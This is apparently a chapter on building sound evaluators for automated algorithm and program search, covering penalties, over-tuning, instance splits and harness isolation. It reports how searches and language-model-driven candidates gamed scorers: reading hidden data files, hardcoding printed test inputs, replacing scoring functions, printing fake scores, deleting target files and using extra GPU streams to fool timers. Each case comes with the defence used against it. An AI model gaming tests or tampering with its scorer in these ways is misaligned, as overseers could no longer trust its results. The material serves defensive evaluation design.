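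A search can find good answers even when every invalid one gets the worst possible score. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to fit n squares into a unit square with the largest total side length, and they scored every invalid arrangement minus infinity. AlphaEvolve still matched the best known results for seven values of n, from 10 to 50, but missed them for some larger values. The team didn't try a softer score on this problem, so it is unclear whether the strict one caused those misses.

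An evaluator can also combine the two approaches. In a problem about covering a grid with rectangular tiles, overlapping tiles brought an infinite penalty. Every row and column also had to contain exactly one uncovered square, and the penalty for breaking this rule grew with the number of extra or missing uncovered squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for the perfect-square grid sizes on which it was scored. Designers can likewise use a strict rule for faults that make an answer meaningless and a graded one for faults that a later edit could repair.

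### Wrong answers that looked fast

A wrong answer needs a harsher rule than a crash because it can look like a very good run. In 2012, Eggensperger and colleagues used algorithm configuration to make the SAT solver Glucose faster. They quickly found a setting with which Glucose seemed to beat every other solver on the industrial formulas of that year's SAT Challenge. When they checked it with the developers of Glucose, they learned that the setting triggered a bug that made Glucose report some satisfiable formulas as unsatisfiable.

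A tuner finds such bugs because they can make a solver faster. To show that a formula is unsatisfiable, a solver has to rule out every possible assignment of true and false, and a bug that makes it skip some of them saves time. If the score contains only runtime, the bug improves the score, and the tuner keeps it.

Eggensperger and colleagues later reconstructed the case with version 2.1 of Glucose. They ran SMAC 12 times with a harness that accepted whatever Glucose reported. They then scored the best setting at each moment of each run on separate test formulas, once accepting Glucose's answers and once checking them externally. With the external check, they gave a setting the worst value, 3,000, if Glucose got even one test formula wrong.

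Between 300 and 3,000 seconds into tuning, SMAC found settings that looked better but sometimes gave wrong answers. The trusting score kept improving, while the checked score climbed to 3,000. Both curves come from the same 12 runs, so the difference is entirely due to the check. The experiment doesn't show which settings SMAC would have found if the harness had checked answers during the search. The developers fixed the bug after hearing about it.

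Giving the whole setting the worst value is important here. Suppose a harness tests 100 formulas and adds a 3,000-second penalty only for the formula that a solver got wrong. One wrong answer then adds 30 seconds to the average, so a bug that causes it but saves 40 seconds per formula would still improve the score. A user who needs correct answers wouldn't accept that bug at any speed, and the SAT Competition disqualifies solvers that give wrong results. For a solver like this, one wrong answer should remove the candidate from the ranking, while a crash can receive a penalty that reflects the harm it does.

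The check also has to cover both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" answers. A solver that reports a formula as satisfiable can supply the values of its variables, and a checker only has to substitute them. Glucose wrongly reported "unsatisfiable", so a checker that tested only those values would have missed the error. To check unsatisfiable results, the harness needs a solver that writes out a proof and a tool that verifies it. If the solver can't write proofs, the designer can include formulas already known to be satisfiable and reject any candidate that reports otherwise.

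Eggensperger and colleagues recommend checking answers throughout tuning. If computing time allows, they also suggest first running a tool such as SpyBug, which looks for parameter combinations that trigger bugs, so that the designer can fix those bugs or exclude the combinations.

### Right answers counted as failures

The typo in the comparison of SMAC with GGA++ caused the reverse error by scoring every solved unsatisfiable formula as a timeout. The unsatisfiable formulas, about half of the set, added the same penalty whatever Glucose did. The score did not change if a setting made Glucose ten times faster on them or made it fail on all of them. SMAC was therefore optimizing Glucose only for satisfiable formulas, although the stated objective covered both kinds.

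The typo is easy to miss because Glucose gives correct answers, the tuner works as designed, and the final setting may be good on half of the formulas. Separating the log by type of answer would have exposed the typo, because the log contained no solved unsatisfiable formulas.

### When failure paid

Older searches ran into the same kinds of faults. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. It includes 32 of 90 submitted stories, chosen because they were striking, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

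In one story from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. One entry was a neural network produced by an evolutionary search. The search led it to open on an extremely distant square, which won many games. The other programs expanded their stored board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. A crash counted as a forfeit, so the network won without playing well. The organizers could have prevented this by limiting the distance of a move, or by not counting games that ended in a crash.

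In another case, a search scored programs by how closely their output matched a target stored in text files. One program deleted the target files when it ran. The test then had nothing to compare and gave a perfect score to that program and every other program in the population. The harness should treat a missing target as an evaluator failure and stop the search until somebody has restored the files.

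Also in 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design a controller for the cables that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. It produced near-perfect solutions almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The controllers applied forces so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero, which the simulation treated as a landing with no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

A rule that rejects infinite or undefined scores, like the one in the AutoML search, wouldn't have caught this, because zero is neither. The harness would have needed a check based on the task. A moving aircraft can't stop unless some force acts on it, so a result with zero force has to be wrong.

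### Repairs that passed because the tests checked too little

The largest documented case of this kind involves GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores them by the number of tests they pass. GenProg had reportedly repaired 55 of 105 defects in real software. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reapplied the published repairs and compared the programs' output with the correct output. Of 414 repairs, 304 gave wrong results on the same inputs that GenProg had used to test them.

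Many of the tests did not check the output. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops and that is normally zero for success. A repair that made libtiff produce a wrong image but finish without reporting an error therefore passed, and 137 of the 155 libtiff repairs did not produce correct output.

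The harness for the programming language php had two faults that made each other worse. It ran the test script, which was itself written in php, with the repaired version of php it was testing. It also ignored the part of the exit status that shows whether a program crashed. If a repair broke php so badly that the test script crashed, the harness could record a success. In their conference slides, Qi and colleagues show an accepted repair that replaced php's main function with a single instruction to exit with code zero.

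These faults spread to other systems. RSRepair, which searched for repairs at random, used the same testing code, and only 5 of its 75 libtiff repairs gave correct output on the test inputs.

Even among the 110 GenProg repairs that did produce correct output on all test inputs, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Often the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed its defect, so a repair that removed the feature passed. One such repair removed a safety check from libtiff and reopened a security hole from an earlier version. Overall, GenProg correctly repaired 2 of the 105 defects.

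Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad repairs, and reran GenProg on the defects it had repaired incorrectly. It found 13 new repairs for two defects, all of them incorrect. After they added tests for those two defects as well, GenProg found no repairs, so the better checks had eliminated the incorrect repairs without leading the search to correct ones.

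They suggest that the correct repairs may lie outside the set of changes GenProg can make, or that its search may be too weak to find them. Counting passed tests gave the search little guidance, because for most defects the original program already passed every test but one. A candidate could then improve its score only by solving the whole problem in one step. Partial credit, which Google recommends, helps only if there are intermediate steps to reward. If four of the five tests are easy and the fifth contains all the difficulty, a program can score 0.8 without making any progress on the hard part.

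### Checking the whole output

Incomplete checks are still common in the benchmarks that language-model searches use. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (*AgentDiscover*, 2026) found several while adapting existing evaluators to their search system.

In one signal-processing task, candidates had to recover a clean signal from a noisy one. The evaluator rewarded outputs that were smooth and correlated well with the clean signal, but it never checked their length. One candidate returned only two samples and scored 0.9259. A signal of two different values can't change direction, and its correlation with another such signal is always exactly 1 or −1, so the candidate only had to match whether the clean signal rose or fell.

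Checking the length removes this exploit but leaves a problem in the score itself. The smoothness term penalizes oscillations that belong to the true clean signal, so the correct answer scores only 0.727, and an output that is too smooth can beat it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues left this part unchanged to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. A high score on the task is therefore weak evidence that a program recovers signals well.

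In another task, candidates reorder a table so that each row begins like the row before it, which lets a language model reading the table reuse work it has already done. The evaluator measured this reuse but didn't check that the result contained the original data. A candidate that discarded the table and returned one long constant row many times scored 0.994. The best valid reordering that Farahbakhsh and colleagues found scored 0.737.

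GenProg had exploited the same gap years earlier. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers used it to try to repair a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In both cases, the evaluator measured how well the output was arranged but didn't check that it contained the same items as the input.

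Farahbakhsh and colleagues now check an output's shape, contents, completeness and use of resources against the original task data before they compute any score. For the delivery company, this means listing every address in the order book and confirming that each appears exactly once in the routes. The list must not come from the planner's output, because any address the planner omits would be missing from the list too. These checks work only if the candidate can't interfere with the scorer, and preventing that takes separate precautions.

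### Numerical tolerances

Computers usually store decimal numbers with limited precision, so a check for equality has to allow a small error. A search can exploit that allowance. One geometry problem that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve was to find a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The original checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to a high precision, and AlphaEvolve placed many of the vertices almost on top of each other.

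Suppose the checker allows an error of 10⁻⁹. A polygon can have 12 vertices in three groups of four, one near each corner of a triangle, with less than 10⁻¹⁰ between the members of a group. From any vertex, the distances to the four members of another group differ by less than the allowed error. The checker therefore accepts all 12 vertices, although the shape is really a triangle and doesn't help solve the problem.

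A smaller tolerance wouldn't help, because the search could move the points closer together. Georgiev and colleagues instead scaled each polygon to a fixed size and divided its error by the square of its shortest side. Moving a group of points ten times closer together typically makes the error about ten times smaller, but dividing by the square multiplies the result by 100, so crowding the points worsens the score. With this rule, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is the same distance from three others, which mathematicians had already found, but none with four.

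They blocked similar tricks with fixed limits. Cylinders that are almost parallel may meet only at an enormous distance, where rounding errors are large, so they required all contacts to lie within a cube with sides of 100. In the problem about convex polygons among points, a set of points scored minus infinity if two of them were too close together or three were almost in a line.

A checker can also be designed to underestimate a score rather than risk overestimating it. The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can pass around a corner in a corridor. If the checker tests the shape only at certain moments, part of it may pass through a wall between those moments. For a three-dimensional version, Georgiev and colleagues moved the shape in very small steps and counted only the parts they could show stayed inside the corridor the whole way. This gave AlphaEvolve's best shape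 a volume of at least 1.81, which is less than 2% below their estimate of its true volume, 1.84. It is also above their estimate of 1.77 for the best earlier design.

Exact arithmetic avoids tolerances, but it may restrict what the search can find. For a problem about points that lie on many lines, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slope and intercept are fractions. The computer can then decide without rounding whether a point lies on a line. But some arrangements of points and lines can't be drawn on such a grid, so the search could never produce them. AlphaEvolve soon found one of the main known constructions, which is itself a rectangular grid of points.

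## Choosing the instances, their sizes and the random seeds

A search scores its candidates on a finite set of instances, so it looks for the candidate that does best on those instances, whereas the user wants good results on new ones. A result is over-tuned when gains made during the search vanish under other instances, seeds, limits or machines. To detect this, designers withhold some instances from the search and use these held-out instances only to judge its final result.

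Over-tuning happens even when every candidate is valid and the harness has no faults. Suppose the delivery company tests 1,000 planners that are all equally fast on average over the regions it will ever serve. Each planner's time varies between regions with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, in a pattern that differs from planner to planner. On N random regions, a planner's average varies by chance with a standard deviation of 20/√N seconds. The luckiest of the 1,000 typically appears about 3.2 of these standard deviations faster than its true average.

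| Regions in the instance set | Standard deviation of a planner's average | Apparent lead of the best planner |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 s | 13 s |
| 100 | 2 s | 6.5 s |
| 400 | 1 s | 3.2 s |

The lead disappears when the planners are tested on new regions. It grows slowly as more planners are tried, and the best of a million would seem to lead by about 19 seconds on 25 regions. Adding regions reduces the lead, but halving it takes four times as many regions. A real search can adapt to the set even further, because it builds new candidates from those that scored well by luck.

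### Easy instances, hard instances and the time limit

An instance on which every candidate times out cannot help a search compare them. A short time limit κ therefore removes the hardest instances from the comparison, even though they stay in the set. Deleting them would not change the ranking, but it would make the bias towards easy instances harder to notice. The 75% rule for choosing κ limits this bias, although the user may care most about the unsolved quarter of the instances.

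Eggensperger and colleagues compared training and test scores on three benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means the solver's settings rank in the same order on both sets, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Solver and instances | Training and test sets | Rank correlation | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clasp on N-Rooks | Similar puzzles in both | 0.99 | Large speedups on both sets |
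| Lingeling on mixed industrial formulas | Easier formulas for training, the hardest for testing | 0.15 | Faster in training, no gain in testing |
| Clasp on LABS | One family of puzzles | 0.42 | Slower even in training |

The Lingeling benchmark came from the comparison of SMAC with GGA++. Its designers removed the formulas that reference solvers couldn't solve in time, trained on the rest and tested on the removed ones. The same split arises when someone tunes on the solvable part of a set and then needs the tuned settings to work on the rest. But the formulas also came from many different applications, which makes a good common setting harder to find, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the failure came from training on easy formulas.

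The three correlations also cover different groups of settings. The 0.15 is for the settings that SMAC returned, and the 0.42 for the best fifth of randomly chosen ones. Correlations tend to be lower among settings that score similarly, so these two figures probably exaggerate the contrast with N-Rooks. The fact that Lingeling's gains did not carry over is stronger evidence.

LABS puzzles ask for a sequence of plus and minus ones that resembles shifted copies of itself as little as possible. Tuning Clasp on these puzzles made it slower even on its own training set, because SMAC replaces its best setting before it has tested the new one on every training instance. If the instances tested so far are unusual, the replacement can be worse on the full set. A later experiment with twice as many SMAC runs and five times the budget slightly improved the training score, but still not the test score.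 Eggensperger and colleagues were surprised that puzzles from a single family varied so much, so instances from the same source are not necessarily alike.

### Random seeds

Many solvers make random choices, and a number called the seed determines them. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but a search can then find a candidate that scores well with that seed by chance.

Eggensperger and colleagues isolated this effect by tuning Saps, a randomized SAT solver, on a single problem instance. They measured search steps instead of seconds, so timing noise could not affect the results. The tuner SMAC scored each setting on 1, 10 or 100 fixed seeds, or on a number of seeds that it varied by setting. They ran each variant of SMAC ten times and tested the settings it found on 1,000 other seeds.

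With one seed, SMAC improved quickly and reached the best training score, but the gain did not carry over to the test seeds. With 10 or 100 seeds, it was slower but generalized better. The version that chose the number of seeds itself was fast and generalized best, because it ran extra seeds only for the most promising settings. Eggensperger and colleagues expect a setting that fails on new seeds to fail on new instances as well.

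They also advise against letting a tuner change the seed. Seed changes are harder to prevent in program search, because a language model can write a seed into the candidate's code. The harness can replace the random number generator or change any seed it finds, then score the candidate again. A lucky seed does no harm when the goal is one mathematical construction that anyone can check, but it doesn't help a company whose planner has to work on tomorrow's addresses.

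A designer with a fixed number of runs has to divide them between instances and seeds. If T runs cover T/r instances with r seeds each, the variance of a candidate's average is

(r × V_instance + V_seed)/T

V_instance is the variance between instances, and V_seed is the variance between seeds on the same instance. The formula's value is smallest at r = 1, so if there are plenty of instances, every run should use a new instance and a new seed. If there are only 20 instances, extra seeds are the only way to use more runs. They reduce the noise from seeds but not the noise from having only 20 instances.

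### Evolved heuristics for bin packing

In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a bin without knowing what comes next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A simple rule called Best-Fit puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

FunSearch evolved a rule called c12 that beat Best-Fit. The search used 20 training instances, each with 120 items of sizes between 20 and 100 and bins that hold 150. These numbers came from an existing benchmark. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) found that c12 chooses one of the tightest fits if an item would leave at most 7 units free in some bin. Otherwise, it puts the item in the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, so it never leaves a gap of 8 to 21.

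This works because no item is smaller than 20. Suppose a bin has 45 units free and an item of size 30 arrives. Putting it there would leave 15 units that no later item could use. c12 puts the item elsewhere and saves the 45 units for something that fits better. If items could be as small as 5, later items could still use the remaining 15 units, and the rule would be much less useful.

Saving space for later items also works only if enough of them arrive. On instances with 500 items, c12 did 2.0% better than Best-Fit on average, but with fewer than 90 items, Best-Fit did better. Herrmann and Pallez suggest that the gain depends on both the number of items and their minimum size. Both are properties of the training instances, so c12 is a shaped solution. Once Herrmann and Pallez understood c12, they replaced its list of conditions with a simpler rule that has two adjustable thresholds. They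 report that this rule is more efficient and works on a much broader set of instances.

The original tests couldn't show how narrow these heuristics were. FunSearch's developers tested c12 on four datasets that all used the same range of item sizes. *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) presented EoH, a similar system that evolves a description of each idea together with its code. The paper's tests of EoH's bin-packing rule varied the number of items and the bin capacity, but drew all the item sizes from the Weibull distribution, as in training.

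In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested five evolved heuristics and five handwritten ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. They left out the two datasets whose distributions matched those used in training and validation.

| Heuristic | Origin | Overall rank out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-Fit | Written by hand | 1st |
| FS1 (the same rule as c12) | FunSearch, uniform item sizes | 2nd |
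| EoC | EoH's code-only version, Weibull sizes | 4th |
| FS2 | FunSearch, uniform item sizes | 8th |
| FSW | FunSearch, Weibull sizes | 10th |

Best-Fit was best or tied for best on 10 of the 12 datasets. FS2 won outright on one dataset but came eighth overall. FSW was the worst on every dataset, including one with Weibull item sizes whose parameters differed from those in its training. The main EoH heuristic did worse than EoC, which it had beaten in its developers' own tests.

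The overall ranking adds up each heuristic's average excess on the 12 datasets, so a dataset with 10 instances counts as much as one with 3,840. This weighting is also a choice about instances, but it's unlikely to have decided first place because Best-Fit was ahead on so many datasets. Someone whose items range from 20 to 100 may still prefer c12. Sim and colleagues argue that such a specialized heuristic has to be worth its cost, which for one FunSearch experiment is an estimated $800 to $1,400.

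Other evolved algorithms have generalized better. *Evolution of Heuristics* reports that its rules for the travelling salesman problem, evolved on uniformly scattered cities, also worked well on other layouts. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026) evolved a radio receiver on one simulated channel and tested it on two others. On both, it delivered about as much data as a neural network trained for the same job. All three channels had the same nominal delay spread and range of user speeds, so the test covered a moderate change in conditions.

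### Size is part of the objective

The size of an instance determines which part of a program takes the most time. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write fast kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. They found that many input tensors (arrays of numbers) in the benchmark they used, KernelBench, were quite small, so launching the kernel took up a large share of the measured time.

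An invented example shows how input size can change which program wins. The original program takes 10 microseconds to launch each of its two kernels. The calculations take another 10 microseconds in total on a small input and 1,000 microseconds on an input 100 times larger.

| Program | Small input | Large input |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 µs | 1,020 µs |
| Merges both kernels into one launch | 20 µs | 1,010 µs |
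| Keeps two launches but halves the calculation time | 25 µs | 520 µs |

A search on small inputs picks the merged version, which is only 1% faster than the original on large ones.

Baronio and colleagues enlarged the tensors in the affected tasks. For new tasks, they required the reference program to run for more than 0.1 milliseconds. These changes reduce the effect of launch time, but 20 microseconds of launches, as in the example, could still take up almost a fifth of a run that just meets the requirement. They also caution that their speedups are accurate only for the tested sizes on their own type of processor.

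Testing on several sizes helps only if the score gives each of them weight. If the harness averages the raw times in the table, the large input almost entirely determines the result. Dividing each time by the original program's time on the same input puts them on a common scale. The merged version then has ratios of 0.67 and 0.99, and the version with faster calculations has ratios of 0.83 and 0.51. The designer can weight these ratios by how often users need each size.

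The tasks need a similar mix of difficulty levels. In one experiment, Baronio and colleagues trained a smaller model only on easy tasks, and the reward soon stopped rising. They attributed this to the model overfitting to one level of difficulty.

### Asking for a program that works at every size

AlphaEvolve's search mode looks for the best construction at one size. In what Georgiev and colleagues call generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that must produce a construction for any size n, and the program's score combines its results for many values of n.

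They used this mode for Kakeya sets. Take all points with three coordinates from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and all arithmetic is modulo p. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the goal is to make it as small as possible. Each program built sets for many large primes, and its score was the average size after normalization, so the largest primes didn't dominate. One construction that AlphaEvolve found has at most

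p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points. The formula slightly improves on the best earlier bound, which had the same first two terms but a less precise remainder.

A good score on many primes doesn't guarantee a good result on the next one. For constructions that looked promising, Georgiev and colleagues asked Deep Think, an AI reasoning system, to derive a formula for the size and prove it. In one case, another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. A proof covers every prime of the required kind, so the result no longer depends on the instance set, but designers of route planners rarely have this option.

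A wide range of sizes doesn't fully prevent over-tuning. In a related problem, AlphaEvolve reproduced a published construction and then improved it slightly with tricks that happened to work for small primes. Reporting the score separately for each size would expose such tricks, since their advantage shrinks or disappears as the prime grows.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve produced more general programs when they showed it earlier best solutions only for small n, while the score could still depend on large n. A plausible reason is that AlphaEvolve can't copy large solutions it wasn't given, so it has to write a rule that produces them. They give no measurements for this effect. They also report much better results when one search covered a family of related problems, such as arrangements with different numbers of points and dimensions.

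### When candidates learn the instances

A candidate doesn't need a general rule if it can discover the test data. Farahbakhsh and colleagues observed this in EPLB, a load-balancing task. Each candidate receives past workloads, chooses how to place the work, and is scored on how evenly its placement handles the next recorded workload. The task is meaningful only if the candidate has to predict that workload.

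The coding agent found two ways around the prediction. It couldn't open the data file, but the programs it submitted ran in an environment with access to it. Programs that read the file raised the balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. A list of forbidden keywords didn't stop them, because a program can assemble a file path from pieces that aren't on the list.

The other method needed no access to the file. The harness returned each candidate's printed output to the agent as feedback, and it replayed the same workloads in the same order at every evaluation. Some candidates printed their inputs, and later ones had the answers hardcoded. In the strongest run, this raised the score from 0.153, the best legitimate result, to 0.201. The two methods started from different scores, so their gains don't show which leak helped more.

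Farahbakhsh and colleagues now give candidate programs only the public inputs and withhold printed output and error messages from the agent. Withholding error messages makes it harder for a language model to repair its programs. A harness can instead report only the general type of error, or return full messages only from public practice instances.

The printed inputs were useful because every evaluation replayed the same workloads. If each evaluation had used a new stretch of recorded data, the fixed answers would have been wrong the next time. Even without printed output, returning a score for each instance gives a search a little information about the hidden set with every submission. Over thousands of submissions, the search can learn enough to adapt to the hidden set, so the harness should return scores on that set rarely or not at all.

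### Building and splitting the set

As a rule of thumb, Eggensperger and colleagues suggest 50 instances if the instances are all similar, and at least 300, preferably more than 1,000, if they are fairly mixed. These numbers are for parameter tuning. Program search may need more, because a language model can write a separate rule for each training instance, which a tuner usually can't do. Testing candidates in stages can make a large set practical.

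The designer should split the instances before the search starts, in a way that reflects how future instances will differ. Petelin and Cenikj (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, show that a careless split can give misleading results. They trained models to predict how five optimization algorithms would rank on a given function. Their benchmark had 24 functions, each in 15 versions that were mostly shifted copies of one another.

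When the training and test sets both contained versions of every function, a model given only the function's number put 5% of the algorithm pairs in the wrong order. A model given a standard description of the function got 10% wrong, and one that always predicted the average ranking got about 30% wrong. The function's number carries no information about a new function, so the first model reached 5% by memorizing results from the training set. When Petelin and Cenikj held out whole functions, neither model did clearly better than the average ranking. If the delivery company plans to expand to new cities, it should likewise hold out whole cities, because orders within a city are similar from one day to the next.

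A sound procedure uses three sets:

1. The search scores and breeds candidates on the training set.
2. The designer uses a validation set to choose among the finalists, or among the winners of several independent searches.
3. The test set judges the single candidate chosen, once. If the designer looks at several test scores and picks the best, the test set has become another training set.

Aït Aoudia and colleagues suggest running a validation tool during the search so that the search stops refining algorithms that have started to over-tune. The validation set then becomes part of the selection, and the search can slowly adapt to it too, so the final test needs other instances. The validation set can also be harder than the training set. Eggensperger and colleagues describe a method that trains on easy instances for speed, selects on harder ones and tests on hard ones. This might have helped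 with the Lingeling benchmark, where no training instance resembled the test instances.

If a program can generate instances, the harness can draw a new batch for each round of the search, which prevents candidates from memorizing them. However, scores from different batches aren't comparable, since an old candidate may rank first only because its batch was easy. The harness should therefore rescore the current leaders on each new batch, along with the new candidates.

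Fresh instances from the same generator still share its assumptions. Testing on new items of sizes 20 to 100 would never have revealed that c12 depends on the minimum size. The designer also has to vary the generator's settings, for example by allowing smaller items or shorter sequences. *RAISE* (2026) automates part of this by searching for instances on which a heuristic does badly and using them to make it more robust. The worst instances may be ones no user will ever have, so the designer should restrict that search to plausible inputs.

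### One winner or a portfolio

Sometimes no single candidate suits the whole set. Suppose the company serves equal numbers of urban and rural regions.

| Planner | Urban regions | Rural regions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban specialist | 10 s | 100 s | 55 s |
| Rural specialist | 100 s | 10 s | 55 s |
| Generalist | 40 s | 40 s | 40 s |

A search that keeps the planner with the best average time picks the generalist. A portfolio of the two specialists would take 10 seconds on every instance if the company always chose the right one. If it chooses wrongly in a fraction e of cases, the average is 10 + 90e seconds, so the portfolio is faster than the generalist if e is below one third. The company could also start both specialists and stop when the first one finishes, which takes 10 seconds on two processors and requires no choice.

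*EoH-S* (2025) evolves a set of complementary heuristics, arguing that a single heuristic is unlikely to be best on very different instances and that even a good one often fails when the distribution or size changes. *EPOCH* (Gungordu, Tursucular and colleagues, 2026) also rewards heuristics for how well they cover the training instances together, and reports that the resulting sets generalize across problem sizes.

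Another method is to divide the problem into subclasses first. *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection* (2025) generates heuristics for each subclass and then selects one for each new instance. This did significantly better than EoH on bin packing and vehicle routing, including on instances it had not seen. The drawback is that each subclass needs its own rounds of generation and testing.

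A designer can use the logs of an ordinary search to judge whether a portfolio is worth trying. The designer takes the best score on each instance among a handful of strong candidates, averages these scores, and compares the result with the best single candidate's average. If the two are close, a portfolio would help little. A large gap may come partly from luck, because the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate performance. The designer should therefore fix the portfolio and its selection rule first, then compare it with the best single candidate on held-out instances, counting selection time.

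## Keeping timing and scoring out of the candidate's reach

A time limit or a penalty only works if the candidate can't change the clock or the score. The candidate must therefore only compute an answer, while a separate process that it can't access enforces the limits, reads the clock, checks the answer and computes the score.

A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system protects from other programs. Nothing protects two parts of the same process from each other. If a scoring script written in Python loads a candidate as a module and calls it, the candidate can change the script's variables and replace its functions.

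In the delivery company's harness, the boundary could work like this:

1. The scorer starts its clock and launches the planner in a separate container that holds only the planner and the orders for one region.
2. The planner writes its routes as a plain list of address numbers.
3. The scorer stops the clock when it has received the complete list, or kills the container at the time limit κ.
4. The scorer compares the list with its own copy of the orders and adds up the length of the routes from its own table of travel times.

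The planner can still print "total length: 0", but this has no effect because the scorer ignores printed text.

### Candidates that shared a process with the scorer

Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that candidates could reach the timing or scoring in four of the eleven mathematical and systems tasks they reused from earlier work. In the signal-processing task, one candidate replaced the function that computes the correlation with one that always returned a billion, and received a score of 200 million. Another printed its own score of a billion and exited, and the evaluator reported that number. The researchers didn't audit every evaluator, so other tasks may have the same fault.

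A candidate that can alter its own score could raise it from 0.78 to 0.80, which would look like ordinary progress. Rejecting implausible scores, such as 200 million on a task where legitimate scores are below 1, would not catch this change, so scoring still needs to run in a separate process from the candidate.

Data passed from a candidate to the scorer can also carry code. In the table-reordering task, the scorer received each candidate's table as a pickle, a Python format for storing objects. Loading a pickle can run code chosen by whoever made it, so a candidate's code could run inside the scoring process.

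Farahbakhsh and colleagues now run each candidate in its own process, pass back only the proposed solution, and accept only the data types they expect. They compute the score in a separate process that never runs the candidate's code. They report that these corrections don't change the scores of valid solutions.

Separate processes may still share files, so a candidate might be able to edit the scorer's code on disk. In the search system AgentDiscover, the agent's container never holds the evaluator. A server copies each submitted program into a second container, which has its own limits and, on most systems, no network access. The second container needs to be secured as carefully as the first, because a submitted program may be able to read data hidden from the agent, as in the load-balancing task described earlier.

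### Why a timer can stop too early

Most of the evidence on timing faults comes from searches for fast kernels on graphics processors (GPUs). These searches score each kernel by its measured running time, often well under a millisecond, and the harness runs on a different processor from the kernel.

The main processor starts a kernel with an asynchronous call, which puts the work in a queue called a stream and returns without waiting for the GPU to do it. The GPU handles the work within one stream in order, but it can process several streams at the same time.

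Suppose it takes 10 microseconds to submit a calculation and 1,000 microseconds to carry it out. The recorded time depends on when the clock stops and which stream the candidate uses:

| When the clock stops | Work in the main stream | Work in a second stream |
|---|---|---|
| When the call returns | 10 µs | 10 µs |
| When the main stream reaches an end marker | 1,010 µs | 10 µs |
| When every stream has finished | 1,010 µs | 1,010 µs |

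KernelBench used the second method. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster kernels for the benchmark's 250 tasks. In their first version, 82 of the 250 generated kernels (32.8%) put work in extra streams, and the apparent overall speedup was 18 times.

KernelBench recorded the end time before waiting for the whole GPU to finish. The calculation was complete by the time it checked the output, so a kernel with a false time could still pass the correctness test.

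Li and colleagues changed the harness so that the main stream waits for all the candidate's other streams before it reaches the end marker. Their final system had an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42. They also corrected other faults, so the drop from 18 doesn't measure the effect of the timing fix alone.

The corrected timer still rewards legitimate uses of streams. If two independent calculations each take 500 microseconds and use half the GPU, running them together takes about 500 microseconds instead of 1,000, and the timer records that gain. However, the harness has to track every stream the candidate creates.

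Reading the clock from another process would avoid this problem, because a complete output can't arrive before the work is done. The extra time to start a process and copy data hardly matters for a route planner that runs for 20 seconds, but it could hide a speedup in a kernel that takes 0.06 milliseconds. If copying takes 5 milliseconds, doubling the kernel's speed reduces the total from 5.06 to 5.03 milliseconds, a difference of 0.6%.

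A harness can use both clocks. The inner one measures small differences, and the outer one times a long batch of calls as a check. If the inner clock gives 0.006 milliseconds per call but 100,000 calls take six seconds, each call takes about 0.06 milliseconds, ten times what the inner clock measured.

### Missing, stored and inherited outputs

An accurate timer can also miss work that the candidate postpones. Users of the CUDA-L1 code found kernels that returned an object resembling a tensor but holding no result. The calculation ran only after the clock had stopped, when the harness compared this object with the correct answer. Li and colleagues now check, before the clock stops, that the output is an ordinary tensor on the right device with memory allocated to it.

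Other kernels stored their results under the memory address of the input. When a new input arrived at the same address, they returned the old result. Returning an old result should fail the correctness test, but the test allowed small numerical differences, and in a few cases the old result was close enough to pass. Some kernels reduced the size of the task, for example by processing a smaller batch.

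Baronio and colleagues found a fault in KernelBench that let a kernel pass without storing anything. The harness ran the reference program just before the candidate, and the candidate's output tensor reused the memory that had held the reference's output. If a kernel computed half of its output correctly and wrote nothing to the other half, that other half still contained the right answers. The kernel passed, and its time covered only half of the work.

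Baronio and colleagues solved this by running the candidate first. But Li and colleagues run the candidate and the reference in random order when they measure speed, because the second program often runs faster with data already in the cache. A harness can do both by testing correctness separately, with the candidate first, and then timing the two programs in random order. It can also fill the output memory with invalid numbers before each run, so that any output the program fails to write shows up as an error.

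### Defences in newer benchmarks

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) is an Nvidia benchmark of 235 kernel tasks taken from AI models. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 53 tasks for Huawei's Ascend processors. Both harnesses included defences against known faults from the start.

| Fault | Lin and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Returning a stored answer | Copy inputs to new addresses before each timed run and test correctness on several random inputs | Offer an optional second test on new inputs |
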